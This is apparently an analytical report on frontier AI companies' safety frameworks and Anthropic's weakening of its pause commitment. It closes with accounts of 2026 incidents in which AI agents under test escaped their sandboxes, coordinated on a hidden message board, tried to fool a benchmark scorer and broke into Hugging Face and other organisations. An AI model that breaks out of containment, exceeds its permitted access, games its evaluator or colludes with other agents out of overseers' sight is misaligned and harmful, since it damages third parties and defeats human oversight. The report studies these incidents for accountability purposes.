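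Some of the companies that fell short had published something. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies with published policies in March 2025, including Meta and xAI, though xAI had only a draft. Ten of the eleven were original signatories. The six original signatories missing from the list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. If the same six had published nothing by February, four of the ten companies that The Midas Project faulted had published something that it considered incomplete.

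Three days before the deadline, the British government added more signatories to its official page on the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the fullest later count, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues found twelve companies with frameworks. Ten were original signatories, and the others were Nvidia and Magic, a small developer of coding models. Six companies had promised a framework but not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are on neither list, and the researchers don't explain why.

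xAI was the clearest late case. It finished its framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline, and the final version lacked the specific capability thresholds that the draft had contained. In July it had released a new model, Grok 4. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in the draft. Removing a threshold after a model has passed it defeats the purpose of fixing limits in advance, whatever the company's reasons were.

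### Two disputed releases in 2025

Google had met the deadline, but within weeks it was in a dispute about what its promises required. On 25 March 2025 it released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "Experimental (03-25)" in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*. The model was then Google's most advanced, but it came without a model card, the report that other companies call a system card. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reported the omission on 9 April. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming. It did not answer a question about outside testing, though it had given earlier Gemini models to Britain's AI Safety Institute to test.

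Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the family became generally available, and would report on dangerous abilities separately. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. He feared that Google would stop publishing separate results for versions it had trained further for special purposes such as coding. Such versions can behave very differently from the original model. Google published a fuller report on the 2.5 family later that year.

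Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads them. The companies promised "public transparency on the implementation" of their safety measures but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so Google can fairly say that it kept the promise as written. The delay still mattered because people were already using the model when outsiders first saw any results. Users can do the same things with a model whether or not its release is called experimental.

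OpenAI went further in April and released GPT-4.1 with no system card. According to Fortune, the company said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models, such as o3, were more advanced. This explanation fits the Seoul commitments fairly well, since they apply only to frontier models, which the companies defined as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

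The definition is also partly reasonable, because if a company has tested its strongest model and found it safe enough, a weaker model will probably be safe too. But this depends on the weaker model having safeguards at least as good, and outsiders could only check whether it is true of GPT-4.1 with published results. A more general weakness is that the definition ranks models against each other, while the danger of a model depends on what it can do. When a better model appears, the commitments stop applying to the models it surpasses, even if they could still help someone make a weapon.

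Fortune reported that critics made similar complaints about the short model card for Meta's Llama 4. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. It published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August.

### What independent graders found

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks in a preprint, using standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wrote 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and assigning responsibility inside the company. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, for instance as a number of deaths from biological weapons or an amount of damage from cyberattacks. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it does not mention, 25 if it partly addresses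 it, and 100 only if its treatment is exemplary. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise.

The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave each of the four groups equal weight. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on responsibility, and two more checked the results.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall is in areas that at least one competitor has already covered in writing.

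Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop theirs, so a score of 34 per cent does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what safety requires. Like the scores for the White House commitments, these scores depend on what companies put in writing, and a careless company can score well by promising a lot. The researchers disclose one conflict of interest: SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

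The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans to keep control of AI more capable than people), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public documents and companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. The experts then graded each domain, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

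The table shows the index alongside the SaferAI scores, which predate version 3.1 of Google's framework and the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's.

| Company | Index, overall | Index, frameworks | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | D- | no framework |
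| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | no framework |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | no framework |
| Mistral | F | F | no framework |

The Future of Life Institute gives Z.ai and Alibaba a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. It says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Z.ai and Mistral both promised a framework in Seoul, while Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the commitments. Existential safety had the worst grades of any domain. The highest was a D+ in the institute's scorecard but a C- in the accompanying text.

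One objection to the grades is that the institute behind them also campaigns on AI policy. It organised the 2023 pause letter and the call to prohibit superintelligence, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, which its page for *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) lists as a related item. Poor grades help that campaign. The panel decides the grades, but the institute chose the panel, and several members have taken public positions on AI. David Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. Each member's grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the others.

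The letter grades should be treated with caution because they depend on how strict the panel chose to be. The order of the companies is more reliable, since The Midas Project, SaferAI and the institute used different methods and all ranked Anthropic first. SaferAI and the institute both ranked OpenAI second. They disagree about Meta and Google, which SaferAI placed almost level because Meta made more explicit promises. However, all three organisations are concerned about AI risk, so they could share blind spots.

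The institute concluded that companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Google's section on biological weapons lacks all three. The panel advised Google to make clear which internal body can stop a release without the agreement of top management.

### Did the frameworks change what companies do?

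The Seoul commitments certainly changed what companies publish. Google was the third developer with a framework when it published its first version on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement, and nine more companies followed. The Seoul deadline explains these nine frameworks more convincingly than the White House commitments explain most of the practices in the previous section. The nine companies had no framework before, they promised one by a certain date, and most of them delivered it around then.

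Some evidence exists about companies' conduct, though it is harder to find. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4. It applied its framework's stricter AI Safety Level 3 Standard to Opus 4 and kept Sonnet 4 at the Level 2 Standard. The company based this decision on test results, as thresholds are meant to work. Google treated Argon similarly in 2026. The Argon safety report also contrasts strongly with the previous year's missing card, and Google has tightened the recommended security for its misuse thresholds.

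Even xAI changed some of its practices. It released Grok 4 without a system card, but nine months later the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reported tests for weapons, hacking and manipulation and stated that xAI had carried them out under its framework. However, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to the decision to release a model. Without such a procedure, the tests give the public useful information but do not restrain the company.

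These cases do not prove that the frameworks led to the safeguards. Anthropic and Google might have added the same safeguards without a written policy, since an attack that used their models would be a disaster for the companies too. The Claude case is the most persuasive because Anthropic treated two models differently on the same day, in line with levels it had defined beforehand.

The promise to pause is the one that matters most when a safeguard fails. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened earlier promises without a clear justification, and note that without a record of changes,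 outsiders can hardly tell a reasonable correction from a retreat.

Since 2025 it has also become harder to tell how much of the companies' safety work is still voluntary. European and Californian rules now refer to safety frameworks, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies, including xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of the improvement since Seoul may therefore be due to legislation.

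## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made its promise to pause eight months before the companies in Seoul made theirs. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures those models required. In February 2026, the company replaced this promise with a much narrower one.

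### How the pause would have worked

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for work with dangerous organisms. Level 1 covered obviously harmless systems, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at Level 2. Models at that level might supply weapons information that a search engine could not, but too unreliably to be of much use. A Level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left Level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training any Level 3 model.

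Each level required two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly security for the model's weights, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model of that level, because a thief could do harm with an unreleased model. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff.

To avoid passing a dangerous level without noticing, Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a rough measure of training effort that also accounts for better methods. It aimed to design the tests so that they would trigger a warning when the model had one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could then grow at most fourfold before the next test, which would leave it a factor of 1.5 below that level.

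If a test gave a warning and the next level's containment measures were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. It could resume if it found that the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one. Otherwise, it had to define the next level and put the containment measures in place before resuming. If a model had already passed the level, the company would lock away the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

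Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would judge its models as if other companies' language models did not exist, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It said it might loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Apart from that exception, the policy came close to the duty that researchers had requested, to hold back whatever competitors do. But Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached a level, and its board could change the policy.

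### Changes before the first real test

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but loosened many of the rules supporting it. The company replaced its fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough below a threshold, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six. It dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing could not support such an exact number. Signs that a model could copy itself had previously triggered Level 3 automatically, but under the new version they would lead to more tests and faster preparation.

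On the web page that records the policy's history, Anthropic admitted to several lapses in the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one field were not designed to provide the sixfold margin. The company thought the resulting risk was minimal. Outsiders know of these small failures only because the company had a written rule and chose to report where it fell short.

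In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests by the time it developed models at the current one. It explained that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct groups. The same revision specified abilities that would call for more than Level 3 safeguards, but the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

The third change came on 14 May 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by "sophisticated" insiders. These are employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's weights, which makes them the best placed to steal it. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than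 from theft. This is plausible if a thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, but less convincing if the thief publishes them, since anyone could then use an unguarded model.

Anthropic also narrowed its promise to protect its models from foreign governments. In 2023 it had promised that even states would be unable to steal a Level 3 model without significant expense. By May 2025 its standard no longer covered state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic reasoned that a Level 3 model would not add much to their ability to do harm.

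### Level 3 in force

Later that month the company released Claude Opus 4 and applied Level 3 to it as a precaution, although Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need it. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This put the burden of proof on the developer, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had asked.

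Anthropic had published its plans for the Level 3 safeguards in October 2024. They included four layers of protection against misuse:

- access controls, with looser settings only for vetted users who have a legitimate need;
- classifiers, which filter requests and can cut off an answer while the model is still writing it;
- slower monitoring afterwards, in which a cheap model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one;
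- a procedure for finding new ways around the safeguards and closing them quickly.

To protect its model weights, Anthropic planned to replace standing access with temporary access that required a second employee's approval and a hardware key. It also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic called these plans non-binding, but it confirmed in later policies that the safeguards in use include classifiers, access controls for trusted users, rewards for reporting flaws and several security controls.

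Anthropic has published little about the cost of its safeguards. In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said only that it had introduced them "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". In version 2.2 of the policy, it expected the security standard alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. That is a serious expense for a company competing for engineers, but it evidently did not stop Anthropic from releasing models.

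The review also gives no error rate for the classifiers, which Anthropic describes as increasingly accurate. The policy required testers to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. But version 2.2 did not specify how long testers should try or what result would count as a failure, whereas in 2023 Anthropic had expected experts to spend at least many dozens of hours attempting attacks on each topic. The company now says it cannot guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting. The policy clearly led to real safeguards, but it is much less clear how well they work.

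It was also unclear in this case how much danger the safeguards were meant to prevent. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such trials end.

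### Version 3.0 and the earlier text

Level 3 had been manageable, but the next steps would have been harder, and by early 2026 one threshold was getting close. On 10 February Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level AI researcher at the company, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It then rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February. The table compares its main clauses with those of version 2.2.

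| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | Anthropic pauses if a model in training matches one that needs Level 3 security and that security is not ready | Anthropic delays only in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| A model already in use without adequate safeguards | Equally strong interim measures; failing those, withdrawal of the model | No equivalent clause |
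| Weights without adequate security | Equally strong interim measures; failing those, deletion | No equivalent clause |
| Safeguards for stronger models | Higher levels, still largely unwritten | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
| Published evidence | Key material on the testing and safeguards of models | Risk Reports every three to six months |
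| Outside review | Advice from experts | Compulsory in limited cases; a yearly check on procedure |

Anthropic must still delay in two situations. Both require a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, and Anthropic must delay until its own are at least as good.

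Neither duty applies if a careless competitor is close behind, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all its competitors would be safe. The policy would then allow it to continue in the situation where companies are most tempted to cut corners. Both duties also depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased models and safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either duty applies.

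Dangerous abilities other than AI research do not trigger a delay. Suppose a Claude model could help a well-equipped team build a weapon deadlier than Covid-19 but could not speed up AI research much. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected to need Level 4 safeguards for roughly this kind of model. Under version 3.0, it promises to apply protections at least as strong as Level 3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on the threat. It also recommends much stronger security for the whole industry but does not promise to wait until that security is in place.

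Anthropic has also changed what it means by "catastrophic". It now uses the word for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", without the figures for deaths and damage that it gave in 2023. Version 3.0 also contains no promise to keep enough money for a pause. Anthropic stated in version 2.2 that the policy helped to satisfy the Seoul commitments, but version 3.0 has no such statement.

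### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced the old duty with two kinds of document. One, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out what the company hopes to achieve in security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. Its goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic will grade its progress in public and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. By 2 April it had achieved two of the goals, launching several ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. The grades will mean more once the projects have results, because starting a project is much easier than making a model secure.

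Risk Reports are more substantial. Each covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risk. In each report the company must describe its safeguards, assess the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If a report relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. Anthropic's 2023 policy had ruled out that argument.

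Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. Anthropic said in February that none of its models yet required it, though it was running trials of the process. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their criticism. This is better than the earlier policy's request for expert comments, and a candid report can tell the public more than the announcement of a safety level. These rules satisfy the researchers' request for disclosure fairly well, but they don't replace a duty to hold back, since Anthropic can report a high risk and carry on.

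Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, of 2 April, added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too. Anthropic accurately described this as a clarification, since it was already free to pause, but the addition did not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2 allowed the Trust to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers, and version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

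Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, requires the complete Risk Reports to be shared with at least 200 employees. Previously, all regular staff could see them. The policy also has a new definition of a highly capable model, the second since February, and Anthropic's remaining duties to delay depend on it. A model now qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace would turn ninefold annual growth in capability into 81-fold growth. The test for a doubled pace is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

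### Reasons and objections

Anthropic defends the rewrite mainly by arguing that if one developer paused development to build safeguards while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. It adds that models' abilities proved hard to measure against fixed thresholds, that American politics had turned away from safety regulation, and that some safeguards are beyond any single company. It cites RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by writing easy standards for Levels 4 and 5, but says it rejected this because it would have undermined the promise's intention.

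Anthropic deserves credit for that candour, but its reasons are not equally good. The difficulty of the safeguards is a weak reason to drop the promise to pause, because the promise was meant for the case where Anthropic could not provide them. Version 2.2 of the policy already handled uncertain measurements by treating a model as dangerous when in doubt, and this had worked with Opus 4. Only the argument about competitors really supports the change. Its strength depends on whether a pause by Anthropic would make the others more careful or let them take the lead, and nobody has tested this. Anthropic itself writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

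Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who gave his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself permanently. However, the warning in the 2023 version was much narrower, because it concerned an imminent global catastrophe rather than competitors without similar policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also treats the original policy as a promise, summarising it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready.

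The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Unlike a complaint about safety, this objection holds even if the new policy is wiser, because people who trusted the old one have still lost something and the next promise will be less credible. He still expects the policy, the Roadmap and the Risk Reports to have some influence on Anthropic's actions, but he sees flexibility as the basic principle of the new design.

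Stuart Russell, who was on the panel that graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute, goes further and says that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is too strong for Anthropic. Version 3.0 permits the company to go ahead at a high level of risk if it judges that the benefits justify it, but this does not show that it plans to, and the company has kept its Level 3 safeguards.

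### The other three companies

The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pause pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that panel members called the changes moving the goalposts. The two texts show that the finding is right about Anthropic, though "weakened" is more accurate than "voided" because two conditional duties remain.

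In 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its framework that lets it adjust its safety requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This weakens any promise to hold back, since a competitor's release can now lead OpenAI to lower its own standard. The provision is still narrower than Anthropic's change, because OpenAI's requirements stand until a competitor releases such a system, while Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence that its competitors are either far behind or safe.

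Google's framework is a retreat from its Seoul promise because it omits the duty to stop development and lets the company consider competitors' conduct before a release. The Future of Life Institute asks Google to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments" and makes a similar request to Anthropic.

Its recommendations to Meta cover measurable thresholds, audits and the treatment of whistleblowers, but do not mention pausing. The published summary also does not identify the clause that Meta is supposed to have weakened. The claim that all four companies have retreated is therefore well supported for Anthropic and reasonably well supported for OpenAI and Google, but for Meta it depends on the panel's judgement.

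### What an amendable promise is worth

Anthropic's promise had some value while it was in force. Anthropic says the policy made safeguards a condition of launching a model and led its staff to build better classifiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Employees could also tell a colleague in a hurry that the rules did not allow a launch yet, which is harder with a goal that the company may miss.

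But such a promise is least reliable when keeping it would hurt the company. Anthropic dropped its commitment to define Level 4 early two months before it applied Level 3, narrowed the security standard in the same month it put that standard into effect, and removed the general duty to pause as its models approached the next threshold. It published a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. Even so, outsiders can learn little about whether a company will stop at a future limit from a rule that the company can rewrite before reaching it.

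Anthropic does keep old versions of its policy online with a list of changes, so anyone can see what it gave up, and critics have used that record against it. The protection against weakening the policy would be stronger if a change took effect only after a waiting period, or needed the consent of someone without a stake in the next release. Anthropic requires neither, and it may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, as it did on 24 February. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now reject an outside reviewer, but for changes to the policy itself, the board only has to consult the Trust.

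## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Most promises in company safety frameworks take effect when a developer releases a model, but most of the activity in this intrusion came from agents running a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

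The three fullest accounts all date from 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter essay, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it carried out with the AI safety group Redwood Research.

### Warnings in May and June

The trouble began on 8 May during ordinary training, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After trying many other approaches, the agent attacked one of the few systems it could reach, an internal server that supplied software packages. The attack failed but left a file on the server. Four days later another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and soon agents were using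 the server as a message board. They were supposed to work separately, but OpenAI had given them a shared login for the server, so they could post notes without hacking it.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. At about the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed online to create files on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence linking this episode to the July attack.

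On 26 June agents took administrator control of the package server. The next day a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Agents kept using the server until their traffic brought it down on 4 July.

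OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. It took the server offline, withdrew the shared login, blocked the flaw it had found and told the server's maker. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call responders had seen it in June. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came into service.

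### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must turn a real software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 of these tasks, some of which may be unsolvable. Those tasks are 22 per cent of the test but made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

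METR found that an agent with an impossible task started the main new message board on the evening of 8 July, and that more than 50 others joined within a few hours. Together they worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

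The agents targeted Hugging Face mainly because they were looking for information about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found 14 sets of exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. The next day agents used these together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running their own commands there. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained more credentials and some internal data.

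OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents on the board refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. Another stopped because Hugging Face was outside its task, but resumed after a fellow agent posted "GO". Training had evidently given the models some ability to recognise the problem, but more than half of the agents on the board took part anyway.

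Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face breach only because the agents had also attacked its internal network. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster, and an alert about unusual activity led to an investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.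 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had not acted with malicious intent.

### Safeguards that were off and safeguards that failed

OpenAI had deliberately run the tests without several of the safeguards it gives customers, including filters that block dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. Removing the filters makes sense because, if they stop every attack, testers learn little about what the model could do without them.

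That reason does not apply to monitoring, which can alert staff without interfering with the test. OpenAI already used software to read the models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not on the ExploitGym runs. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved them after studying the incident, so this does not show what its July monitors would have caught. OpenAI also found that its customer safeguards can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It measured this with a test it wrote after the incident, and no outsider has confirmed the result.

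Other safeguards failed. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared server that did. OpenAI closed one route through that server, but the agents found another. The alert of 27 June worked as intended, but the people who received it let the test continue. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

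Training also contributed. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward when it succeeds at a task, which makes whatever it did more likely in future. Some agents had received rewards after breaking into parts of their environment to finish a task. In one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found that agents probed their environment in this way increasingly often as the run went on. Better isolation might have contained such a model but would not have removed the tendency.

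### What the outside investigators could check

Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 agent records with the original reasoning. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that, apart from removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that, while editing, it considered that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings.

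OpenAI also decided which questions the investigators could answer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) drew attention to the narrow period investigated, 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but almost all the records it examined date from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, wrote that the scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

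The number of agents and their apparent motives therefore have some outside support. The account of the missed warnings and the claims about which safeguards would have worked come only from OpenAI. The missed warnings embarrass the company, which makes its account of them easier to believe, but outsiders cannot tell whether that account is complete. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The investigations would examine whether particular training runs taught the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

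### Breaches at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. Six of them had led to break-ins at three real organisations. All six took place in or through test environments that belonged to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

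Meta confirmed a similar breach in August, as Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, reported. The table sets these cases beside OpenAI's.

| Developer and model | Cause given | Harm | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a server connected to the internet | Code run on 41 Hugging Face servers; credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories taken | 10 days from the first break-in |
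| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Internet left open by mistake; the fictional target shared its name with a real website | Credentials taken; access to several hundred rows of a company's data | At most four months |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Internet left open by mistake; the model published a booby-trapped software package | Package run on 15 real systems; a security company's credentials taken and used | At most four months |
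| Anthropic, internal research model | Internet left open by mistake; unable to reach its target, the model scanned about 9,000 others | One company's online application broken into | At most four months |
| Meta, Muse Spark | A similar mistake in the test set-up | One outside company breached | Not stated; Meta confirmed the breach in August |

Anthropic dates its earliest incidents to April but does not date each one, so four months is an upper limit. The company began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. It had not reached one of them by the time it published, and the other two had not noticed the break-ins. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer, which is a practical argument for the incident reporting that researchers had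 requested.

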